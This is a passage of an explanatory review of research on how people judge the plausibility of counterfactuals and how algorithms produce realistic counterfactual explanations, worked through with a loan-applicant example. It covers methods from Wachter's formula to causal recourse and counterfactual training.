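A correlation can't show whether people use similarity to the actual world to judge plausibility or see plausible events as more similar to it. *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility* (De Brigard, Henne and Stanley, 2021) reports seven studies with 6,405 participants. When people attended to differences between the imagined world and the actual one, they thought the two less similar and tended to find the counterfactual less plausible. Attending to what was identical had the opposite effect on both judgements. This is better evidence than a correlation that comparing the two worlds affects judgements of plausibility, although thinking about the differences may also remind people of obstacles that made the event unlikely.

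These results imply that the same altered case can be more or less believable depending on its description. A loan applicant might doubt "your debt would have had to be 5,000 lower" but accept "with the same job, salary and address and a debt of 15,000, you would have got the loan". A distance measure gives both descriptions the same score because the numbers are the same.

The link between similarity and plausibility also holds beyond personal memories. In a study listed in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events*, more than 400 younger and older adults answered questions about counterfactual statements in eight areas of general knowledge. Plausibility again correlated strongly with perceived similarity, especially among older participants.

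### Imagining the same alternative again

If people judge an alternative by comparing it with the facts, they could find it less believable when they have more time to compare. *Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) used a similar procedure to test the effect of repetition. Students imagined better versions of bad memories, worse versions of good ones and neutral changes to neutral ones, such as paying for a coffee in cash rather than by card. The next day they imagined half of the alternatives one more time and the other half four more times. The table gives average ratings out of 5 from the 30 students whose data the researchers analysed.

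| Kind of alternative | Plausibility, imagined once more | Plausibility, four times more | Ease, imagined once more | Ease, four times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 2.89 | 2.59 | 3.52 | 3.96 |
| Worse | 3.02 | 2.86 | 3.68 | 4.08 |
| Neutral | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.85 |

Repetition made the alternatives easier to imagine and more detailed, but less plausible. The average drop in plausibility was less than 0.2 of a point. The effect size looks large (η² = 0.37) because it compares the drop with how much it varied from person to person, not with the length of the scale. Neutral changes were rated about a point more plausible than the others, so the kind of alternative mattered far more than repetition.

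Earlier studies had found that repeatedly imagining a future event makes it seem more likely. De Brigard and colleagues suggest that people can compare an imagined past, but not an imagined future, with a memory, so each detail they add to the past gives them another chance to notice a difference. They did not collect similarity ratings, so their data cannot confirm this explanation. If it is right, an applicant who spends weeks thinking "if only I had owed 15,000" may find that alternative less and less plausible, while a plan to owe 15,000 next year may come to seem more realistic.

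Stanley and colleagues thought they had partly confirmed the effect of repetition, because better alternatives seemed less plausible when participants had imagined them before the experiment. Their figures appear to show the reverse. They treat a higher novelty score as more novel and report a negative correlation between novelty and plausibility (−0.27), so the newer alternatives seemed less plausible.

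The repetition study also weakens Kahneman and Tversky's proposal that people judge what might have happened by how easily they can simulate it. With repetition, ease and plausibility changed in opposite directions. Among the alternatives that students re-imagined only once, the neutral ones were both the hardest to imagine and the most plausible.

*Plausibility sampling rather than difficulty influences sequential selection of episodic counterfactual thoughts* (Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard, 2025) compared plausibility and difficulty in another way. Participants recalled one event and then imagined four different versions of it in turn. In the larger of two experiments, with 332 people, the fourth version was rated 0.38 points less plausible than the first on a five-point scale, and 0.26 points less vivid. The researchers report no change in difficulty, but difficulty ratings rose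 by 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.27. They also rose slightly in the smaller experiment (p = 0.08), so a small link between difficulty and plausibility is still possible.

Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026) concluded in *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty* that plausibility does not depend on how hard an alternative is to imagine, although their first experiment, with 91 people, found that the two were related. Ease of imagining seems to be a minor influence at most, so a designer should not assume that an explanation is believable just because people can picture it easily.

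### Fit with knowledge

An alternative can also be believable because it fits people's general knowledge. Morales-Torres and colleagues cite a computational model by Connell and Keane (2006) as evidence that people rate events as more plausible the better those events fit general knowledge. On this view, "if you had earned 45,000" is believable because people in many jobs earn that much, whatever this applicant earns now. It also explains why a house with 2.312 rooms is implausible, since nobody knows of a house with a fraction of a room.

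Goulding and Friedman (2021), in *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, suggest that people judge whether something is possible by how similar it is to events they know about. The comparison is with everything a person has seen or heard of, rather than only with the one event that happened, so it resembles data plausibility more than it resembles Lewis's account.

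Many writers assume that the closer an alternative is to the facts, the more probable it is. Van Hoeck, Watson and Barbey (2015), in *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, write that a counterfactual makes the fewest independent changes to the actual circumstances and is probable because it deviates so little from them. This works if the facts were ordinary, but the alternative nearest to unusual facts is almost as unusual as they were.

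*Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of John, who usually takes between 20 and 30 minutes to drive to work but took 40 today. If he had taken less than 40 minutes, how long would he have taken? The answer closest to what happened is 39 minutes and the most typical is 25, but an answer such as 33 seems better than either. Similarly, the smallest change that would secure a loan for an applicant with an exceptionally large debt may still leave a debt that hardly anyone has.

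### The likelihood of the "if" and the "then"

A reader can doubt a counterfactual explanation in two places. Perhaps the applicant could never have owed 15,000, or perhaps the lender would have refused anyway. Petrocelli and colleagues (2011) combined these doubts into a measure that they called counterfactual potency:

potency = likelihood of the "if" × likelihood of the "then", given the "if"

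A counterfactual's potency is the likelihood of its "if" multiplied by the likelihood of its "then", so potency is low when the "if" is implausible, even if the "then" is convincing. In four studies, potency predicted how strongly a counterfactual influenced people's judgements of regret, causation and responsibility.

We can compute potency for two suggestions to our applicant, using invented likelihoods. Suppose a reader thinks there was a 0.2 chance that the applicant could have owed 15,000, a 0.4 chance that the applicant could have earned 45,000, and a 0.95 chance that each change would have led to approval. The smaller debt has a potency of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and the higher income has a potency of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the income suggestion is twice as potent.

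But this applicant could have reached an income of 45,000 only by taking a course and borrowing the 3,000 fee, and with that extra debt the model would have refused again. An applicant who realizes this might lower their estimate of the likelihood of approval, given the higher income, to 0.05 rather than zero, since there may be another way to pay the fee. The potency of the income suggestion then falls to 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, which makes the debt suggestion more than nine times as potent. A method that holds debt constant while it raises income would not account for this, because it treats approval as certain under both suggestions.

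Applicants may also doubt the "then" for reasons unrelated to the figures. Van Hoeck and colleagues describe a student who failed an exam after studying the wrong material. If the student believes that the right material would have been too difficult anyway, "even if I had studied it, I would have failed" seems more realistic than "if I had studied it, I would have passed". An applicant who thinks the lender is biased might similarly believe they would have been rejected anyway. Applicants can't check the "then" by rerunning the model, as a program can, so they have to trust the lender.

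An explanation with a potency of zero can still be useful. For example, an applicant who is told that the decision would have been different if they were of another race may consider that "if" impossible but still use the explanation to contest the decision.

### A compromise between the actual and the usual

If people settle on about 33 minutes for John's drive, they are giving weight both to what happened and to what usually happens. Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, modelled this compromise mathematically. They started from the structural causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. These models also contain background variables, whose causes lie outside the model. In Pearl's version, when someone imagines a change, every background variable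 keeps its actual value, and only what they change and its effects can differ.

In Lucas and Kemp's version, each background variable keeps its actual value with probability s, which they call stability. Otherwise the imagined world gets a fresh value, drawn at random according to how common each value is. If U is the actual value and U′ the imagined one, the rule is:

P(U′ | U) = s·δ(U) + (1 − s)·P(U′)

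The term δ(U) puts all the probability on the actual value, and P(U′) is the usual distribution. Suppose a factor is present, its base rate is 0.3 and s is 0.7. The model keeps the factor's value with probability 0.7 and redraws it with probability 0.3. A redraw makes the factor present with probability 0.3, which adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The factor is therefore present in the imagined world with probability 0.79 and absent with probability 0.21.

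If the same factor is actually absent, it can appear only through a redraw, so the probability that it is present in the imagined world is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Removing an uncommon factor (0.21) is therefore more than twice as likely as adding one. Kahneman and Tversky found the same asymmetry in students, who removed surprising events more readily than they introduced unlikely ones. Lucas and Kemp's rule produces this asymmetry without a separate preference for what is normal. Their model can also represent mutability by giving some variables a lower s than others.

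The rule lets people reason from effects back to causes. In Lucas and Kemp's example, a person cooks bacon on 90% of occasions, and air currents carry the smoke to the alarm on 90% of occasions. This time both happened, and the alarm went off. The question is which of these causes would have been different if the alarm had been silent.

With s at 0.5, the bacon and the right air currents are each present in the imagined world with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The alarm is then silent with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975. The probability of bacon without the right air currents is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which is 49% of the probability that the alarm is silent. Someone who reasons this way will conclude that, if the alarm had been silent, there is about an even chance that nobody was cooking bacon. But if the person imagines someone disabling the alarm, its silence is no evidence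 about the bacon, and the probability of bacon stays at 0.95. In Pearl's version, imagining the alarm silent never changes whether the bacon is present.

Lucas and Kemp ran six experiments and reanalysed four by another researcher. Their model predicted people's judgements better than several rivals, including some limited to minimally different worlds. The value of s that best fitted their own data was 0.53, about halfway between ignoring what happened and keeping all of it fixed.

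Philosophers had already given reasons to doubt that people consider only minimal changes. In one example, a man with four siblings considers the statement "if I had more siblings than I do, I would have exactly five". Five is the smallest change, but he could just as reasonably imagine having six. A counterfactual explanation that stops exactly at the lender's threshold makes the same kind of minimal change.

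### Closeness in causes, not in numbers

People might choose 33 minutes for John simply because 33 is close to 40. Or they might infer that traffic was heavy today, imagine a day with slightly lighter traffic, and work out the driving time from that. Quillien and colleagues designed an experiment in which these two explanations make different predictions.

Participants learned about an alien animal that eats between 1 and 10 berries a day. On some days it has an enzyme in its blood, which makes it eat either very little or a lot. On other days it eats a moderate amount. Participants looked at records for 40 days and then answered questions such as this: the animal ate one berry today, but if it had eaten more, how many would it have eaten? They rated every possible number.

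An animal that ate one berry probably had the enzyme. If people keep this cause the same when they imagine the animal eating a different number, they should find very large numbers plausible as well as small ones, even though large numbers are far from one. Participants' ratings did shift towards both extremes. The shift was weaker or absent in two control groups, one of which learned that eating affects the enzyme and the other that the two are unrelated. The groups' ratings differed significantly, although all three had seen animals eat each number of berries equally often.

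Lucas and Kemp's model, which Quillien and colleagues extended to this task, matched the average ratings closely (r = 0.96). The best-fitting s was 0.64 for the enzyme but only 0.09 for everything else that affected how much the animal ate. These results come from 207 of the 294 participants, because the researchers excluded 26 who misunderstood the causal relationship and 61 who had not learned how many berries the animal tended to eat. The experiment therefore shows how people reason once they understand a causal system, but someone who has just been refused a loan may understand very little about how the lender decides.

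Averages also hide large differences between people. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another and asked each of them 56 questions. Some were counterfactual, such as how likely a mouse would have been to have one hormone if another had been absent. The median s was 0.26. A few students had values above 0.75, and for about one in five, the best-fitting model was one that ignores what actually happened. Lucas and Kemp's model correlated at about 0.95 with the average counterfactual judgements, but at only 0.64 with those of individual students.

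### Normality and what comes to mind

Probability seems to affect which alternatives people think of as well as which they believe. Phillips and Cushman (2017) proposed that people faced with endless possibilities first sample those that are likely and valuable, and Morales-Torres and colleagues set out to test this account. The first of the four versions of a remembered event was usually more plausible than the fourth, which fits the account's claim about likelihood. But the drop was modest, at 0.38 on a five-point scale. Alternatives that come to mind later can be almost as believable as the first ones, so an explanation does not have to match a reader's first thought.

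The part about value concerns a different sense of "normal". Something can be normal because it ought to happen, even if it usually doesn't. If most lenders ignore overtime pay, a lender that counts it is statistically unusual, but an applicant who thinks it only fair to count it may still think of that alternative first.

Byrne writes that people tend to imagine something better in place of something morally bad. Byrne also describes experiments that show how quickly people can think of moral alternatives. Participants read about immoral acts, such as an airline passenger insisting that the crew move a Muslim passenger out of the next seat. They rated the acts at about 5 to 10 on a scale where 100 meant definitely acceptable. After imagining circumstances in which the acts would be acceptable, even for only 20 seconds, they rated them at about 45 to 50, although they had learned nothing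 new.

Most participants changed the facts, for instance by supposing that the other man had been rude or acted suspiciously. They rarely imagined a world with very different moral norms. This fits Van Hoeck and colleagues' observation that counterfactual thoughts seldom alter natural or social laws. But Byrne's participants were told to make the act acceptable, so the experiments show what people can readily imagine, not what they would imagine unprompted.

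### When similarity and probability disagree

A second applicant also earns 40,000 and owes 20,000. Last year she took out an 8,000 car loan, as 30% of comparable people did, and missed a 5,000 raise that only 10% of them received. Getting the raise or not taking the loan would have changed the decision. With the raise, her income minus debt would be exactly 25,000. Without the loan, her debt would be 12,000 and the result 28,000. Both altered cases are typical of the lender's records, so data plausibility gives little reason to choose one over the other.

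A method that minimizes the total change recommends the raise, because 5,000 is less than 8,000. In Lucas and Kemp's model, with s at 0.7, the raise appears in the imagined world with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the car loan disappears with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the larger change is seven times as likely. If the two changes are independent, the probability that at least one happens is about 0.234. An applicant who reasons this way and imagines having got the loan will imagine a world without the car loan about 90% of the time.

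Participants in the similarity experiments rated how similar two situations felt, which is different from adding up differences in money, so the results do not show that the raise is the more plausible alternative. This applicant may feel that a year without the car is very similar to the actual year, and that a year with the raise is not. If so, perceived similarity and probability both favour the alternative without the car, and only the distance measure favours the raise. The berry experiment is also evidence against using numerical closeness as a stand-in for the closeness people care about.

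A minimal change may still be better for other purposes, such as showing where the threshold lies. Kuhl and colleagues' Alien Zoo experiment compared how well the closest counterfactuals and more typical ones help people learn, which is a different question from which ones people believe.

The value of s does not affect the choice between the raise and the car loan, because each changes one background factor and the ratio of their probabilities stays at seven to one. It matters when alternatives change different numbers of factors. Suppose the applicant could have got the loan through one rare change, with a base rate of 0.1, or through two common changes, each with a base rate of 0.7. If s is 0.7, the rare change has a probability of 0.03 and the common pair 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.044, so the pair is more plausible. If s is 0.9, the probabilities are 0.01 and about 0.005, so the single change is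 more plausible. Rehder and colleagues found values of s on both sides of the point where the order switches, so two applicants with the same history could disagree about which explanation is more realistic without either being mistaken.

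## How algorithms make counterfactual explanations realistic

A designer who wants realistic explanations has to define realism in a way a program can calculate. Most methods do this by extending the formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, which rewards only closeness to the original input and a changed decision.

### Searching for the closest case

The original method looks for the altered case x′ that minimizes:

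λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual case, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case x′, y′ is the output needed for a different decision, and d is the distance between the two cases. The first term, the prediction loss, is large when the output is far from the one needed. λ sets how much weight the loss gets relative to the distance.

Our loan applicant earns 40,000 and owes 20,000, so the model's output is 20,000, and approval needs 25,000. Suppose the method lowers the debt by t thousand. The formula becomes λ(5 − t)² + t, which is smallest when t = 5 − 1/(2λ). If λ is 1, the method lowers the debt by 4,500, which is not enough. If λ is 10, it lowers the debt by 4,950. The method therefore repeats the calculation with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target. It ends up at a debt of 15,000 or, by the same calculation, an income of 45,000.

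To choose between possible counterfactuals, the method needs a distance measure that can compare different features. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the recorded values from their own median, and add up the results. A change therefore counts for less if the feature varies a lot from person to person.

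Suppose the lender has three approved applicants on file, whose incomes have a MAD of 8,000 and whose debts have a MAD of 5,000. In practice, a lender would calculate the MADs from all its records.

| Altered case | On file? | Total change | Change divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 45,000, owes 20,000 | No | 5,000 | 0.625 |
| Earns 40,000, owes 15,000 | No | 5,000 | 1 |
| Earns 50,000, owes 20,000 | Yes | 10,000 | 1.25 |
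| Earns 42,000, owes 10,000 | Yes | 12,000 | 2.25 |
| Earns 60,000, owes 25,000 | Yes | 25,000 | 3.5 |

The weighting breaks the tie in favour of the higher income because incomes on file are more spread out, but that spread is weak evidence of how hard it would be for this applicant to earn more.

### Restricting the search to plausible cases

To make the result realistic, a designer can require the altered case to belong to a set P of plausible cases:

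minimize d(x, x′), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ ∈ P

Here h is the model's decision. Some methods require the counterfactual to be in P, while others add a penalty for implausible cases to the original formula. A strict constraint only removes options, so it can never bring the counterfactual closer to the actual case, and it can leave no options at all.

Both things happen to our applicant if P contains only real cases. The nearest approved applicant earns 50,000 and owes 20,000, so the method suggests earning 10,000 more, twice the increase the model requires. If the applicant can't change their income, the method finds no counterfactual, since no approved applicant on file earns 40,000. Paying off 5,000 of debt would be enough for approval, but the method misses this option because a small file leaves out many combinations that are just as possible as the ones it contains.

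Finding the closest counterfactual can be difficult even without a plausibility constraint. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the computational complexity of this search and reports that, for most types of model, no known algorithm is always fast. Plausibility constraints do not seem to make the search easier. Most methods therefore use shortcuts, and the counterfactual they present as the closest may not be.

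### Rules, density and prototypes

A method can require the altered case to obey rules instead of requiring a real case. The simplest rules limit each feature to possible values, for example by excluding negative ages. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) uses rules about combinations of features, such as the rule that nobody under 17 has a doctorate. A program can extract these rules from the data. The method takes counterfactuals from DiCE, a widely used program that generates several different ones at a time, and moves each to a nearby case that breaks no rule. If the move returns the model's decision to the original one, the search continues from there.

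On four datasets, between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule. The corrected ones broke none, and on most datasets they were less than 10% further from the original case. This suggests that counterfactuals can obey such rules and stay almost as close to the original case, but one that obeys them can still be hard to believe. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a one-bedroom, one-bathroom Manhattan flat of 679 square feet is worth less than a million dollars. DiCE's counterfactual enlarges the flat to 1,750 square feet. The corrected version has 1,568 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms.

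This correction follows the rule that a flat with fewer bedrooms and fewer bathrooms than another can't be larger. The example file contains a 704-square-foot Brooklyn flat with three bedrooms and two bathrooms. That one record makes every one-bedroom, one-bathroom flat above 704 square feet "unrealistic". Adding bathrooms satisfies the rule, although most readers would probably find the large flat with one bathroom easier to believe.

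Other methods estimate how common different cases are and require the altered case to lie in a region of high density. They often measure density only among people with the desired outcome, so an altered loan applicant should resemble approved applicants. *FACE* bases the density requirement on the model's reliability, not on what readers believe. Models tend to be less reliable where they have little training data, especially near the boundary between two decisions. An applicant who moves into a region with little data may get the loan and then fail to repay it.

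Density is hard to estimate when there are many features, so some methods use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then reconstructs the case from them. Because the network has learned to reconstruct real cases, its outputs tend to look like real cases. A method can reject candidates that the network reconstructs badly, or it can search among the compressed numbers directly. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write the second approach as follows, where E compresses a case, G reconstructs it and δ is the change to the compressed numbers:

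minimize ‖δ‖, subject to h(G(E(x) + δ)) ≠ h(x)

Suppose the network describes each loan applicant by one number. Raising it by 1 adds 10,000 to the income and 2,000 to the debt, because people on file who earn more also tend to owe more. Each unit improves the result by 8,000, and our applicant needs 5,000, so the method raises the number by 0.625. The explanation becomes "if you had earned 46,250 and owed 21,250, you would have got the loan". This is typical of the data and true of the model, but the extra debt did nothing to secure approval and is included only because higher earners usually have it.

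A prototype method pulls the altered case towards a typical member of the desired class. The median approved applicant in our file earns 50,000 and owes 20,000. Raising our applicant's income to 45,000 leaves them 5,000 away from this prototype, while cutting their debt to 15,000 leaves them 15,000 away. A mild pull would therefore make the method suggest the higher income, and a stronger pull would move the suggested income past the threshold towards 50,000.

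### Paths and causes

A typical case may still be out of reach from where the applicant is now. *FACE* tries to deal with this by linking records that are close to one another and looking for a chain of links from the applicant to an approved case. Each link has a cost:

cost of a link = length × w(density at its midpoint)

The function w is larger where data are sparse. If it is the negative logarithm, a link through a region with a density of 0.05 has more than four times the weight of an equally long link through a region with a density of 0.5. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the chain with the lowest total weight among those that end where both the density and the model's confidence are high enough. Users can also delete links, such as those that would require a divorce.

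Suppose the lender also has two refused applicants on file, one who earns 43,000 and owes 21,000 and one who earns 46,000 and owes 22,000. If the method links records that differ by no more than 6,000 in total, it can connect our applicant, through both of them, to the approved applicant who earns 50,000 and owes 20,000. It cannot reach the approved applicant who earns 42,000 and owes 10,000, because nobody on file lies in between.

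But each position along this chain belongs to a different person, so the records do not show that anyone moved from one position to the next. Nor does the gap in the data prevent our applicant from paying off 10,000. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which extends *FACE*, therefore calls the link between a path through the data and actionability a hypothesis. The counterfactual that *FACE* finds also depends on its settings. In the original tests on artificial data, strict settings produced no counterfactual, looser ones produced a good one, and still looser ones produced a bad one.

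Causal methods replace the search for an altered case with a search for an action. Karimi and colleagues formulate the problem like this:

minimize cost(a), subject to h(x_a) ≠ h(x)

Here a is an action the person can take, and x_a is the resulting case. To find x_a, the method infers the background variables of a structural causal model from the facts and then recalculates the variables that the action affects.

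For our applicant, the method would account for the 3,000 course loan and ask for an income of 48,000 instead of 45,000. Causal effects can also reduce the raise an applicant needs. If a different applicant with the same figures would use 250 of each extra 1,000 of salary to pay off debt, a raise of 4,000 would be enough, because it would bring the debt down to 19,000. A method that treats income and debt as independent would ask for a raise of 5,000.

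These calculations are only as accurate as the causal model. Karimi and colleagues point out that nobody can recover the full model from observed data alone, since different causal models can fit the same data. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that a wrong model may recommend actions that take more effort than necessary or do not work. It proposes methods that need less causal knowledge, such as estimating how an action affects people similar to the applicant. This estimate may be wrong for an applicant whose circumstances differ from theirs. Karimi and colleagues found that most methods avoid the problem by changing each feature independently.

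### Why the closest counterfactual can look like an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Programs that generate such examples look for the smallest change that alters the model's output, and Wachter and colleagues define an ideal counterfactual in the same way. They noted the overlap and called DeepFool, one of these programs, a counterfactual by a different name.

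Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that, for a model whose output is a weighted sum of the features, the two kinds of program can give exactly the same answer. If w is the list of weights and g is the gap between the current output and the one needed, the smallest change in straight-line distance is:

δ = g·w / ‖w‖²

The lender's model gives income a weight of 1 and debt a weight of −1, so the formula splits the gap of 5,000 evenly between a higher income and a smaller debt. DeepFool would give the same answer, and so does Wachter and colleagues' method with the right settings and straight-line distance.

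That suggestion is reasonable, because income and debt affect whether people repay. Problems arise when a model also responds to things that don't affect repayment. Suppose that, because of a coincidence in its training data, the lender's model adds 2,500 to the result for every extra phone number on the form. The closest counterfactual might then be "if you had listed two more phone numbers, you would have got the loan". A search for the smallest change will find any such weakness, because it looks for whatever changes the output most over the least distance.

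Images offer far more room for this, since a program can change hundreds of pixels by amounts too small to see. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, used Wachter and colleagues' method to alter an image of a handwritten 9 so that a model would classify it as a 7. The model was highly confident in the new classification, but to a person the image looked almost identical to the original 9.

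Keeping the altered case close to the data does not fully solve the problem. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that an autoencoder-based explanation method solves the same mathematical problem as an attack that searches for natural-looking adversarial examples, if both use the same networks and may change every feature. *FACE* and similar methods might reject the extra phone numbers if nobody on file lists that many, but not if plenty of people do.

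In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) therefore call a counterfactual adversarial if it changes the model's output but not the correct answer, regardless of the method that produced it. They imagine a bank where human experts make the final decision and can overrule the model. The experts would ignore the phone numbers, so an applicant who acted on that explanation would gain nothing.

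Researchers used four datasets about law school grades, credit and reoffending to test three explanation methods and three adversarial attacks. Real experts were not available, so the researchers simulated them with a simple program that decided each case by a majority vote of the five most similar records. The attacks often did better than Wachter and colleagues' method at finding changes that the simulated experts accepted, partly because the attacks made larger changes. The choice of distance measure had a small effect.

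The quality of the model mattered more. When Leemann and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels in the training data, accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but the counterfactuals became clearly more adversarial. Training models to resist attacks made the counterfactuals less adversarial, with the largest improvement on the law school data. These results cast some doubt on Wachter and colleagues' view that explanations differ from attacks because they use a better distance measure. They also suggest that some explanations are unrealistic because the model is poor.

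### Describing the data instead of the model

If an unrealistic explanation is a symptom of a flaw in the model, a realism constraint may hide the flaw. Suppose nobody on the lender's file lists three phone numbers. A method that stays close to the data will suggest a smaller debt instead of more phone numbers. This explanation is true and more useful to the applicant, but an auditor will not learn from it that listing more phone numbers improves an applicant's chances.

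Altmeyer and colleagues make this objection in general terms. Every valid counterfactual changes the model's output, so validity can't be used to choose the one that best describes the model. In their digit example, a method called REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's compressed numbers, produced a convincing 7. But the autoencoder had learned what a 7 looks like separately from the model, so the image may show little about what the model had learned. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it fits the real distribution of cases in the target class, and faithful if it fits the distribution the model has learned.

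The distribution a model has learned can be estimated by starting from random inputs and repeatedly adjusting them, with some noise each time, so that the model associates them more strongly with the target class. The ECCCo method uses no separate model of the data. It looks for counterfactuals that are close to the original input and that the model associates strongly with the target class and classifies with little uncertainty.

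The table shows their results for Californian housing data. Both measures are average distances, so lower is better. The first pair of columns is for ordinary neural networks, and the second is for networks also trained to model the data.

| Method | Unfaithful (ordinary) | Implausible (ordinary) | Unfaithful (data-trained) | Implausible (data-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
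| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

With ordinary networks, ECCCo produced the most faithful counterfactuals, but they were by far the least plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues consider this correct, since these networks had not learned what realistic cases look like. With the data-trained networks, ECCCo and REVISE did about equally well on both measures, so the conflict between faithfulness and realism largely disappeared.

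These figures support part of the objection. REVISE was less faithful than ECCCo on ordinary networks but no less faithful than the closest counterfactual, so its realism did not reduce its faithfulness in that comparison. ECCCo also has a built-in advantage, because it optimizes the same score that the researchers use to generate the samples for their faithfulness measure. The argument about hidden faults does not depend on these figures, because it follows from the fact that a constraint on the data can exclude a true explanation.

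Researchers who work on images treat realism as one requirement among several. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) points out that a model can have meaningless local quirks even among realistic images, so a realistic counterfactual may still exploit one. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires a faithful counterfactual to be realistic, to have neighbours that the model classifies in the same way, and to change the image in the direction to which the model is most sensitive. Nobody can check these conditions directly for complex images, so the paper tests whether the counterfactual also changes the output of a retrained model. This is a sensible way to filter out accidental quirks of a single model. But if that model is in use, its quirks still affect the people it is used to judge, and an auditor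 may be looking for them.

A more radical approach is to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals while the model is learning and compares them with real cases from the target class. It then adjusts the model to associate the real cases more strongly with that class and the counterfactuals less strongly. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two adjustments start to cancel out. The method also trains the model to keep its prediction the same for counterfactuals from early in the search, when the input has barely changed.

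The researchers tested this on nine datasets with two measures of implausibility. Implausibility fell most, by about 94%, for artificial data arranged in circles. On two credit datasets, it fell by about 10% on the measure based on average distance, and by 50% and 25% on the one that compares whole distributions. Neither measure improved significantly for artificial data with overlapping classes.

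After the new training, the search found valid counterfactuals for fewer cases. The share fell from 100% to 72% on one of the credit datasets, and from 99% to 68% on census data. The researchers argue that longer searches would find more, and that the training removes easy but meaningless solutions. If so, some of the lost explanations were like the phone-number example, and the model no longer has the fault they revealed.

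This answers the objection better than constraining the explanation, because the explanations are realistic only to the extent that the model has changed. But it helps only if the lender is willing to retrain the model, and an applicant refused under the old model still needs an explanation of that model. The training also lets the lender influence which features matter. The researchers used it to make models less sensitive to age, but warn that a model owner could also shift the decision towards features that some groups find harder to change.

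### What one person can change

So far P has been the same for everybody, but people differ in what they can change. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) adds individual limits to the causal version of the problem. The method must find an action that the person can take, that changes the decision, and that leads to a plausible case. They count a case as plausible if it is at least as likely, given the data, as the person's original case.

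Their main tests used artificial loan data based on a German credit dataset. The simulated people could change up to four features: income, savings, loan length and loan size. The researchers then restricted each person to three, two or one of these, chosen at random. One program was given the true causal equations, searched a grid of possible actions and accepted only plausible results. The other, a neural network called iCARMA, is much faster but penalizes implausible results without ruling them out.

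| Features the person can change | Grid search: decision changed | iCARMA: decision changed | iCARMA: result plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With fewer features, the grid search finds a valid answer for fewer people. This is partly because it never gives an implausible answer, but its success rate also fell when the researchers dropped that requirement. iCARMA still finds a change for most people, but the resulting cases become increasingly unusual.

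Average cost shows little of this. For the grid search, it rose only from 0.057 with four features to 0.077 with one. But it covers only valid recommendations, and most people had none with one feature. A lender that reported only the average cost would make the system look almost as good for people with few options as for everyone else. Cost is also measured as a distance, which may not match the effort people have to make.

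Preferences caused fewer problems than strict limits. When simulated people ranked the four features by difficulty but ruled none out, the grid search changed as many decisions as before. With one way of converting ranks into penalties, iCARMA suggested changing the hardest feature to only 2.9% of people, compared with 85.2% when it didn't use their rankings. But the share of plausible results fell from 88.6% to 53.2%. Avoiding changes that people find hard can therefore make the suggested cases less typical, even when no change is ruled out.

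All these preferences were generated at random, not collected from real applicants, so the percentages show what happens if people's options are limited in this way, not how many borrowers would be left without a workable suggestion. The same applies to a test in which Budde and colleagues randomly assigned each simulated person a race, which affected which two features the person could change but not their finances or the model's decision. The recommendations differed between groups in both how much change they required and how plausible they were. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same four features would have missed these differences.

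## Experiments comparing realistic with minimal explanations

Only a few experiments have compared how people respond to realistic and minimal explanations, and the results conflict. In the best-known one, people did better with minimal explanations. In others, people rated realistic explanations more highly or had no consistent preference. However, the experiments measured different things, and the realistic explanations usually differed from the minimal ones in more than realism.

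### The Alien Zoo

Kuhl and colleagues tested whether people learn more from realistic explanations. They expected this because someone who repeatedly sees cases from a model's training data might form a more accurate idea of the data. They used an invented subject so that prior knowledge wouldn't affect the results.

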